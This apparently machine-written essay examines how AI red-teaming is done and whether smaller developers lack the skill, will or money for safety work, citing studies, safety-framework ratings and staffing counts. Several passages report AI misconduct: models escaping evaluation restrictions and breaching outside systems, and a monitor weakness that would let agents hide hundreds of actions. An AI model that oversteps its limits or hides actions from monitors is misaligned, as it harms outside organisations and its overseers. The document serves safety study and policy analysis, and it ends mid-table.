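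Red-teamers need to understand a product and its users to define the threat. Microsoft's red team starts with the harm a system could do and works back to how someone might cause it. A model used to summarise patients' records can do more damage than the same model used to help people write stories. A small model may lack the information needed to help with biological weapons, so testing it for that could waste time.

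*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) provides a list of questions to guide red-teaming, including which version of the model to test, how much risk is acceptable, and what blind spots the testers may have. Any developer can use the list, and a downstream team that knows its customers well may be able to answer some of the questions better than a leading lab.

Red-teaming began as a military exercise in questioning plans. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize AI companies for mostly using it to look for flaws in models they have already built. They want red-teamers to ask much earlier whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. Managers and lawyers can help answer these questions, so a small developer could do this in a few meetings. The rest of their proposal covers a system's whole life and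 would need far more staff. They don't test whether teams that follow the proposal find more failures.

For the second stage, a guide can list the kinds of tester a team needs, but the developer still has to find them. Microsoft's team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on how chatbots should respond to people in distress. Testers may have to read a lot of disturbing material. Microsoft recommends letting them stop when they need to and giving them mental health support. That is harder if a company has only one tester.

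*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had created or reused collections of attacks. All had a computer science background, 15 were doctoral students, and only three came from industry, so their answers reflect academic research more than product testing. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computing, although some thought it would help.

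Software helps most with the probing itself. Microsoft's free program PyRIT supplies ready-made prompts, automates several published kinds of attack, and scores the answers. Microsoft's testers also found that simple methods often work as well as ones that need a lot of computing power and full access to the model. This helps small teams, but they still have to give the program a goal and think about the whole product. In one video-processing service, the testers found a serious weakness in an outdated piece of ordinary software, which they would have missed if they had tested only the AI model.

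A small team may also need permission to test a model that another company hosts. One interviewee said OpenAI had cut off their lab's access because the red-teaming broke its terms of use.

Judging severity often takes specialist knowledge. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, AI judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. An answer about bomb-making may look alarming but contain instructions that would not work, and one interviewee said that successful attacks are not always as harmful as they seem. Another, working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country.

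Written guidelines can pass on some of this judgment. Microsoft was developing guidelines for conversations with distressed users that included examples of acceptable and risky answers and ranked the possible harms by severity. Such guidelines work best for harms that somebody has already studied.

At Microsoft, the red team reports failures and the people who build each product fix them. Majumdar and colleagues recommend recording each failure, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and checking that the fix has not caused a new problem. Otherwise, they say, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". A small team can keep this record in a spreadsheet, but some fixes take more skill. Microsoft fixed the video service by updating the software and cutting off its network access. A model that gives harmful answers may need more safety training, which can cause over-refusal. A downstream team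 that can't retrain the model may have to add a filter or limit what the product does. One round is unlikely to be enough, and Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair with its Phi-3 models.

### How results differ between teams

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, concludes that red-teaming results can change significantly with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the model's access to tools (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For the first two factors, it cites a study by researchers at Google.

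Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Software generated the instructions for each conversation from a template, which set the rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push, and sometimes which demographic group to target. The researchers then compared samples of these conversations with two earlier exercises, one run by Anthropic and one a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. They also included conversations that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged because it behaved badly. They sorted the conversations into 20 subjects, and these six show how much the exercises differed:

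| Subject (share of conversations) | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, especially about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | 9% | under 1% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
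| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |

A developer who relied on only one of these exercises would know a lot about some subjects and almost nothing about others. None of the three spent much time on advice and recommendations, the subject users flagged most, though this may matter less than it seems because users also flag answers that are unhelpful but harmless. The table shows what the testers tried, not necessarily where the model failed.

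These differences do not show that some testers were better than others, because the exercises used different models and gave people different tasks. The topics of the STAR conversations largely follow its instructions, which should encourage small developers because instructions are easy to copy. Weidinger and colleagues judged by eye that their conversations were less clustered than those of the earlier exercises, and they say the more detailed instructions cost nothing extra.

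The choice of raters mattered even when the model stayed the same. For attacks involving hate speech or stereotypes, the researchers had some conversations rated by members of the targeted group and some by outsiders. They report that matching raters to the group made the ratings more sensitive to harm. Two people rated each conversation and explained their reasons. If their ratings were far apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. A small team could copy this procedure, but if all its members have similar backgrounds, they may agree and still miss the harm.

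Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises, including the tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found three kinds of team: hand-picked specialists, crowds of online workers or event visitors, and AI models that attack other models. The crowds had little time and tended to stick to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, so more difficult areas may have gone untested. Specialists explored different risks in more detail. The AI attackers relied on software trained to recognise offensive answers using older data that covered only some kinds of offence.

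Specialists also had more time than the crowds, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. A crowd with the same advantages might have found much of what the specialists found. To separate skill from time and access, researchers would have to give all three kinds of tester the same system under the same conditions. None of the six exercises did this.

#### When testers find nothing

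Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. Suppose a team holds 1,000 conversations with its chatbot and gets no harmful answers. If these were a random sample of real conversations, the team could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.3 per cent (3 divided by the number of conversations). At a million conversations a month, that could still mean up to about 3,000 harmful answers.

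Red-teamers choose what to try, so their conversations are not a random sample. Seeing 1,000 deliberate attacks fail is more reassuring than seeing 1,000 ordinary chats go without a problem, but only about the kinds of attack the red-teamers tried. If they tested only in English, they have learned much less about how the chatbot behaves in Korean.

A second tester can help estimate how much the first one missed. Suppose the first tester finds 20 failures and the second, working separately, finds 15. If 10 failures are on both lists, the second tester found half of the first one's failures, so her 15 are probably about half of all failures. That makes about 30 in total, of which the two have found 25. If only 2 failures are on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of about 150, of which they have found 33.

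A developer can estimate how many failures remain undiscovered by having two people test a model separately and counting how many failures both of them find, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate will be too low if both testers overlook the same kinds of failure, as two people with the same training easily could. A small developer would therefore learn more from a second tester with a different background, such as someone from customer service, than from another programmer.

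### Public challenges and shared test sets

A small team can start with what others have found. The organisers of one of the six exercises released all 38,961 of their attacks. Public challenges also produce a lot of material, and one interviewee helped run a competition with more than two million conversations. Another interviewee got into the field by entering a competition, so people may gain some skill from competitions as well as data.

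People outside large labs can contribute to this work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues first invited the people whose collections or papers had the most downloads and citations. The 12 who had created their own collections included an undergraduate and a high school student.

Crowds tend to find the easy failures, which are a sensible place for a developer to start because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, real attackers also prefer simple methods. Reusing a well-known collection of attacks also lets a team compare its model with others. A team that fixes every failure a public collection reveals has probably dealt with much of what a casual attacker would try.

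Some protection also carries over to situations the developer did not train for. Microsoft did all post-training for its Phi-3.5 models, including safety training, in English. Its red team found that refusals still worked surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. These are all widely written languages, though, and the team said it needed to do more work on languages with less text available.

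#### What they miss

Shared red-teaming collections reflect their creators' ideas of harm. Interviewees who reused them usually accepted their categories, and sometimes thought their own data was varied because it covered every category. But one found that the many harmful actions in BeaverTails, a popular collection, were mostly the same ones in different words. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from HarmBench because he thought the labels were wrong. Someone with less experience could easily have kept them.

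Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested models with single questions, a practice Anthropic warns against. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. Public collections of test prompts also go out of date. If a developer trains its model to refuse every prompt in a collection, a good score will show little about how the model handles new prompts.

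How a model fails can depend on language and culture. One interviewee asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would harm his eyesight. In English, it warned him harshly and sarcastically that he would go blind, while in Chinese it told him not to worry and to keep using his phone. A translated list of forbidden topics would miss both answers, because the question is harmless.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that fixed test sets, which are mostly in English, leave out how people understand and act on what an AI system tells them. For example, an elderly customer might ask her bank's chatbot how to move her savings because a caller has told her they are at risk. The chatbot could give clear, accurate instructions, and she would send the money to a fraudster. A public collection might have hundreds of prompts about explosives and none like hers.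 According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, most AI safety research assumes that the user is trying to break the system, which she is not. They think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker gets it on purpose.

Schwartz and colleagues recommend following red-teaming with field tests, which show how often a failure happens in normal use. They also say that many organisations lack the skills to turn feedback such as user reviews and complaints into product changes, though their position paper does not measure how common this is. At the bank, the fraud staff could probably describe the usual scams in an afternoon. Someone would then have to turn those stories into test conversations, decide what a good answer looks like, and check that the chatbot still helps customers who really want to move their savings.

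## Do smaller developers lack the skill, or the will and the money?

A bank's chatbot might help a customer send her savings to a fraudster because nobody at the bank knew how to test for this, because someone knew how but had no time, or because managers thought the problem wasn't worth fixing. The chatbot would look the same to an outsider in each case, but the remedies are different. No study shows which explanation is most common among smaller developers. But companies seem to learn difficult things quickly when they expect to profit from them, so a shortage of safety skill may often come from earlier choices about what to learn. Most of the evidence concerns labs that train their own models, including some very large companies, and little concerns teams that build on models trained by others.

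### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when somebody offers a developer help or a government imposes a duty:

| What the developer lacks | Free tools | Free expertise | A legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Runs them, but may pick the wrong ones or misread the results | Improves a lot | Does the required work badly, or hires someone |
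| Money or time | Improves if the tools save staff time | Improves if the experts do the work, less if they only give advice | Does the required work and cuts something else |
| Will | Uses them if they cost almost nothing | Declines, or accepts for the sake of appearances | Does what the regulator can check and little more |

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay on how AI companies choose safety measures, presents a model in which a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety. The model calls this limit the developer's safety budget. People who want safer AI can either find safety measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to raise the budget.

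Redwood describes three situations. A rushed but reasonable developer shares the safety advocates' concerns but can't slow down, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind. A developer with limited political will cares much less about the risks but makes concessions to people it needs, such as valuable employees who might quit. Other developers act under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff and choose whatever will satisfy those groups.

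An invented example shows why the difference matters. A small developer has 10 staff-weeks to spend on safety and could do any of three things:

| Measure | Staff-weeks | Harmful incidents prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Install an output filter | 2 | 20 |
| Improve the safety training | 8 | 40 |
| Red-team the product and fix the failures | 10 | 30 |

A reasonable developer installs the filter and improves the training, which prevents 60 incidents. If free tools halve the time each measure takes, it can carry out all three and prevent 90. Doubling its budget to 20 weeks would have the same effect.

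Suppose a regulator demands a written risk report that takes eight weeks and prevents no incidents. A developer that still allows only 10 weeks for safety will write the report and install the filter, which prevents 20 incidents. Redwood argues that the budget stops being a useful measure of safety once someone else decides how to use it.

The reasonable developer in this example also knows which measures prevent the most harm. A team without that knowledge might spend all 10 weeks on red-teaming because a customer once asked about it, and prevent 30 incidents instead of 60. A skilled team that cares little might allow only two weeks for safety work, install the filter and prevent 20. Both teams have taken one measure out of three, so an outsider would have trouble telling which lacks skill and which lacks will.

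A lack of skill can also weaken a developer's will to act. Redwood notes that a developer may neglect a risk because it doubts the risk is real, in which case good evidence could change its mind. But someone has to produce that evidence, and a developer with no one who can test its model may see no reason to worry or to hire a tester.

Legal duties don't show clearly whether a developer lacks skill or will, because a developer lacking either could comply on paper and achieve little, as Ontario's hospitals may have done with the surgical checklist. Redwood expects laws to name particular measures rather than cap the total risk and let companies find the cheapest way to meet the cap. Legislators would have to choose those measures in advance, and partly for how easily outsiders can check them. Offering free expertise is a better test, since a willing developer that lacks skill should accept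 it and improve.

### Where the specialists work

The best public count of technical safety staff by organisation is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that estimates 604 full-time staff at 67 active organisations. These are some of its figures:

| Organisation | Type | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | 50 |
| Anthropic | Leading lab | 40 |
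| METR | Outside evaluator | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | Leading lab | 30 |
| Apollo Research | Outside evaluator | 19 |
| OpenAI | Leading lab | 15 |
| Meta | Large technology company | 5 |

Mistral, Cohere, xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list. The four companies in the table have 90 of the 604 staff, about 15 per cent, while the UK institute, METR and Apollo together have 100. Although the specialists are concentrated, many work at organisations that test or study other people's models.

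The figures are rough because the author made "an intuitive guess" from each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. This method could miss staff at organisations that publish little safety research. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The author replied that some of the increase came from adding organisations and changing the method.

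Mint's early 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a different count. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 per cent of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic is about three times the forum post's estimate, mostly because it defines safety work more broadly. The forum post covers teams doing technical safety research. Glass.ai also included security work, efforts to protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but would not give their own. Neither count covers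 smaller labs well, so the evidence that those labs have few specialists is mostly that nobody has found any.

Even if a lab with 50 employees cared as much about safety as the leading labs and gave it 3.4 per cent of its jobs, it would have fewer than two people for safety training, capability evaluation and red-teaming. A new model needs much the same tests whether 50 people built it or 5,000, so a small lab would have to give safety a much larger share of its jobs to do the same work. That is a problem of money even if skilled people are easy to find.

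*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, argues that downstream teams mainly lack investment. The author thinks talent is truly scarce only in securing the systems that train and run AI models, where perhaps a few dozen people do fundamental work. Most other safety work, such as deciding whether an agent needs access to every client's file, has to happen where organisations use AI. Airlines and hospitals similarly employ their own safety staff instead of leaving the job to the companies that make aircraft and medical devices.

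The essay does not measure how much of the shortage is due to money. It cites a figure that 70 per cent of banking firms use AI agents in some way but fewer than 12 per cent call their governance strategy well defined and resourced. A bank might lack a good strategy for want of skill, money or interest. The author, who has reviewed almost a thousand CVs over a decade, also admits that nearly every organisation finds it hard to hire security talent, so a company that decides to invest may still wait a long time for the skill. The startups in earlier interview studies complained mainly about time, which fits the essay's argument better.

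### Fast followers

The best argument against the skill explanation is that training a strong model also takes tacit knowledge, and many companies outside the leading labs have acquired it. Some of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best of these were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Companies that can stay that close at something so difficult can presumably learn to run a safety test.

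This is a serious objection for smaller labs with strong models, but it has less force for downstream teams that never trained a model. It also applies best to large, well-funded companies such as Alibaba. And the gap does not measure how much a lab can learn from papers alone, because, as Redwood notes, advances in capability also spread through products, hiring, conversations and hacking. A competitor can use a leading lab's chatbot and see what is possible, but it can't see the failed safety tests that came before the release.

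Safety work may also be harder to learn than capability work, even for equally talented and willing people. An engineer who changes the training recipe can find out fairly quickly whether the model got better at coding, but a low score on a dangerous-capability test is ambiguous. Simon's argument about trustworthy checks therefore applies better to capability work. In the absorptive capacity model, the same lab could have a high γ for capability research and a low γ for safety research.

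Customers also pay for capability, so fast followers, like the firms in Cohen and Levinthal's study, have a commercial reason to invest in learning. The fast followers' success is good evidence that they can absorb difficult knowledge when they have a reason to, but weaker evidence that they already have the skill to do safety work well. It suggests that they lack this skill partly because they lacked the will to develop it, since a lab that can learn to train a model could have started learning to test it at the same time.

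If this is right, we would expect labs to build safety teams once they see more reason to. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has set up an Alignment & Preparedness team and is recruiting researchers to study the risks of more capable AI. But ByteDance is only one company, and a very rich one, and setting up a team is little evidence of how good its work will be.

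A smaller developer that wanted to use published safety methods would not have much time. If Google DeepMind applied its reported six-month publication delay to a safety method, a developer four months behind DeepMind could have a model that needed the method about two months before the paper came out.

#### Rebuilding GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Motivated outsiders rebuilt that version, and Shevlane interviewed several of them.

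One was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of model he had never used, and he had hardly used TensorFlow, the software he needed. He spent about 200 hours on the project and thought OpenAI's released code was "basically 80% of what you need". Google gave him free computing worth about $43,000. In June he announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2.

Leahy's model was much worse than he had thought. Rowan Zellers, who had led the training of a similar model, said that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important training settings. Zellers expected much better results with another month and more money.

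In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released a version that was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model at predicting text and better than the second largest. They had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no reply. They trained ten models with free computing worth $500,000, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought someone could do it for under $10,000 by training a single model slowly for more than a month.

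Two students matched most of a leading lab's work in about six months without its help, a much better result for published material than Collins found with the TEA laser. This supports the view that code contains most of what a competent reader needs.

But the successes also happened under conditions that safety work often lacks. Leahy misjudged his result, the same kind of mistake that novices make with safety tests, and found out because others could compare his model with OpenAI's. The Brown students could afford nine unnecessary attempts because Google paid. Google wanted people to use its chips, and GPT-2 was good advertising for them. The students first applied through Google's website without success, and got the computing after finding someone at their university who knew the head of the programme, so they needed a personal contact for the money but not for the knowledge.

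The builders were also highly motivated. Leahy said that OpenAI's secrecy had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and that it was "much cooler to do something scary". Safety work can attract ambitious people too. Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a set of models that write and detect fake news, in about two months with help from Google. But they were professional researchers who could expect many people to read their paper.

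Leahy eventually decided not to release his model. An OpenAI manager had explained the risks of misuse to him without changing his mind. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Leahy admired, completely changed his mind by arguing that AI researchers needed a norm of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. In this case, one conversation was enough to make him willing to hold the model back, but a conversation that short could not have taught him how to train it properly.

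### Comparing safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Four of them are neither leading labs nor American technology giants: Magic, a startup that builds coding models; Cohere, a Canadian startup that sells models to businesses; Naver, a South Korean internet company; and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Naver and G42 are big businesses, so only Magic and Cohere are clearly small.

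METR checked each framework for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a release, and an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the same twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

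| Company | METR's elements present (of 9) | Rating by Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The ratings cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

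Magic, Naver and Cohere have the three lowest ratings, so size and experience probably matter. But NVIDIA, one of the world's richest companies, rates only a little higher and includes fewer of METR's elements than Magic. The five companies that state no intention to elicit a model's full capabilities are Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. NVIDIA could probably afford to hire people to write such a commitment and carry it out.

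G42 is the closest case here to a test of what free expert help can do. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third in the ratings, ahead of Google DeepMind. If smaller developers lack skill, we would expect a willing company to do well with expert help, as G42 did. But SaferAI also did the rating, using criteria based on its own researchers' earlier work, so it was partly marking a document it had helped to write. G42 had also chosen to work with experts, so the result does not show what a less interested company would do with the same help.

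Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54 per cent by adopting the best provision that any of the twelve companies had published on each criterion. The median company scored 18 per cent. Since the frameworks are public, any company could copy the wording.

This gap varies by subject. On risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, a company that combined the best provisions would score 75 per cent, while the median company scored 20. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Other industries have long had both roles, so a company doesn't need rare AI expertise to create them. Missing governance therefore seems to come more from a lack of will or money than from a lack of skill.

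In risk analysis, by contrast, even a combination of the best provisions would reach only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development. If so, a smaller lab could not copy them from anyone, and experienced staff would have to help invent them.

Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. A lack of skill hardly explains this, since even a thin framework like Cohere's counts as publishing one. But a company with no evaluators might have a decent reason to hold back, because it could not run the tests that a good framework would commit it to.

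#### What the documents leave out

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more than its framework discloses or less than it promises, and that outsiders can't tell which without an independent audit. They checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could receive credit for a capability threshold that it had set far too high.

The reasons a company gives can be just as hard to interpret. Cohere left risks from models that act or copy themselves autonomously out of its framework, saying that research on those risks was methodologically immature. A skilled team could reach that view after reading the research carefully, but a team without the time or interest to look into the subject could give the same reason.

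xAI's behaviour gives a clearer sign of weak will. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although it had committed in its framework to share them. The company evidently knew how to write a threshold, so missing skill is a poor explanation for deleting one.

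Broader ratings have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on AI risks, grades companies on their overall safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave the Chinese lab Z.ai a score of 1.12 and the far larger Meta 1.10, both a D. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last.

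Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the two editions, which were about seven months apart. Companies can gain or lose a few key people in that time, but they rarely build or lose a whole body of expertise. New priorities or changes in what each company disclosed explain the moves more easily.

The grades depend heavily on disclosure. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute used mostly public material and a survey of the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Answering takes some staff time but little technical skill, so a company's silence may mean that it did not care, was too busy, or did not want an advocacy group to grade it. Mistral's last place shows that it disclosed little that impressed the reviewers, but its engineers might still be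 able to run a good evaluation.

Companies' safety documents may become even harder to interpret as laws attach penalties to them. California requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Neither rule applies to smaller developers. A company that fears a fine may promise less than it actually does. Stelling and colleagues think companies should accept this risk, because frameworks are meant to let outsiders hold companies to them.

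### Accidents at well-staffed labs

Money and specialists have not been enough to prevent basic failures at the leading labs. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models breach real outside organisations, the Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies employ some of the most experienced evaluators in the field.

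One explanation is that people with the skill lacked the time or authority to use it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants. Robinson thought specific rules and new laws would not be enough and the companies needed to change their culture. This is one former employee's account, but he knew the company's safety reporting well.

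Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees and thinks Anthropic has a better safety culture than OpenAI, but he has met people at Anthropic who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their competitors. He bases this on his own conversations, so he can't say how common the attitude is. If it is common, expertise may have made some staff too confident to check their work.

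Money and skill also don't guarantee that a company will keep its priorities. According to Mint, in 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new safety team led by two of its best-known researchers. Within a year both had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. A smaller lab could never have promised that much computing power, but it could have kept a more modest commitment.

Leading labs run more tests with more capable models, so they have more chances for something to go wrong, and they have published some of their failures. The accidents therefore do not show that these labs are worse at testing than smaller ones. A smaller lab could leave the same opening in its test environment, and if its model was too weak to find it, nobody would notice the mistake until a stronger model ran there.

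## Can hiring, outside evaluators or public support supply the missing skill?

A smaller developer without safety expertise can hire a specialist, bring in an outside evaluator, learn from other companies or ask a government for help. Any of these can pass on skills that papers leave out. But leading labs can pay the most and have the models that specialists most want to study, so much of the help currently goes to them, even though they need it least.

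### Hiring and training

Hiring is the most direct way to move tacit knowledge, because the person who has it joins the developer. British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser partly from staff who changed jobs. Shengyi Huang led the open reproduction of RLHF before he worked on Tülu 3.

A small developer's first safety specialist should be worth the most, because a developer's ability to understand and use outside research grows fastest when it has little of it. But specialists usually go where the pay and the research are best, and a leading lab can outbid a small company even if it would gain less from the hire.

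Relying on one specialist is also risky. She would be the single "gatekeeper" that Cohen and Levinthal warned against, and the developer would lose the skill if she left. She could reduce this risk by writing down her procedures and watching a colleague carry them out.

Training programmes increase the supply of specialists. MATS, a non-profit, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, passing on skill through personal contact, as Collins would recommend. Leading labs support it in small ways. Its *Financial Transparency* page, for example, lists about $120,000 worth of access to ChatGPT and Codex from OpenAI in 2026.

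How much such programmes help smaller developers depends on where their graduates work. A programme could accurately report that nearly all its graduates work in AI safety even if none had joined a company with fewer than 100 staff. According to the counts of safety specialists, most work at leading labs, government institutes, evaluators and research non-profits, so most graduates probably do too.

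Part of the reason may be what newcomers read. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues that most safety work has to happen where organisations use AI. It responds to someone with AI safety experience who was considering a job leading AI adoption at an ordinary company. Its author had once held what the essay calls the default view, after reading well-known books and websites on AI risk. This is one person's experience, but persuading a few dozen graduates to consider ordinary companies would cost very little.

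### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can be cheaper than a permanent specialist because several clients share the same staff. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Evaluators also specialise, so a developer may need more than one. For example, METR studies what AI agents can do on their own, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology.

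Funding for the sector rose sharply in 2026. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, nearly as much as all of the funder's earlier grants to Epoch AI combined.

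METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. It had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described it, soon after it became independent in December 2023, and it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. It has since raised nearly five times as much. Donors may intend the money to last several years, but METR now seems to have more trouble finding skilled people than funding.

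#### Time for smaller clients

A smaller developer can't buy METR's time, because METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on risk assessments. Its list of updates for January to early November 2026 has eight entries on reviews or tests of a named company's models or safety systems, six of Anthropic's and two of OpenAI's. This focus is sensible for an organisation that studies the most advanced agents, but it means a developer with a weaker model is likely to wait a long time.

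As a rough estimate, an evaluator with 30 technical staff that assigns three people to each test for 20 working days could finish 120 tests in a year of 240 working days. If preparation and writing doubled the time, and staff spent half the year on research, it could finish about 30. With different priorities, a handful of evaluators this size could probably test most smaller labs' main models once a year. They could never test every downstream team's product, because these teams include any company that adds a chatbot to its website.

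Outside evaluators often have to rush their tests, even of leading labs' models. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

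The companies' release schedules left these evaluators short of time, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies have "all the bargaining power". A smaller lab could attract an evaluator by offering a month with its model, training data and engineers, which would give the evaluator time to develop methods that it can't develop in the time a leading lab allows. The offer would appeal most if the smaller lab's model were strong enough to interest the evaluator.

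Vals AI and consulting firms are more realistic choices for a downstream team because they sell to businesses. A bank could use Vals AI's results to help choose a model. It would still have to test its chatbot on its own customers' problems, because an industry-wide test is unlikely to include the scams the bank's fraud staff know about.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. Embedded evaluators, as the companies call them, can study how a lab trains and monitors its models as well as test the finished product.

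Anthropic started with staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and pays for their work. Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, so Accenture may have a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

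From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. They found these in three weeks at a company with its own specialists, which suggests that a smaller developer could learn a lot from a similarly short outside review.

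On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The descriptions of the work below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the limits from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026):

| Organisation | Work at OpenAI | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|
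| Apollo Research | Checks whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information, for example to protect intellectual property |
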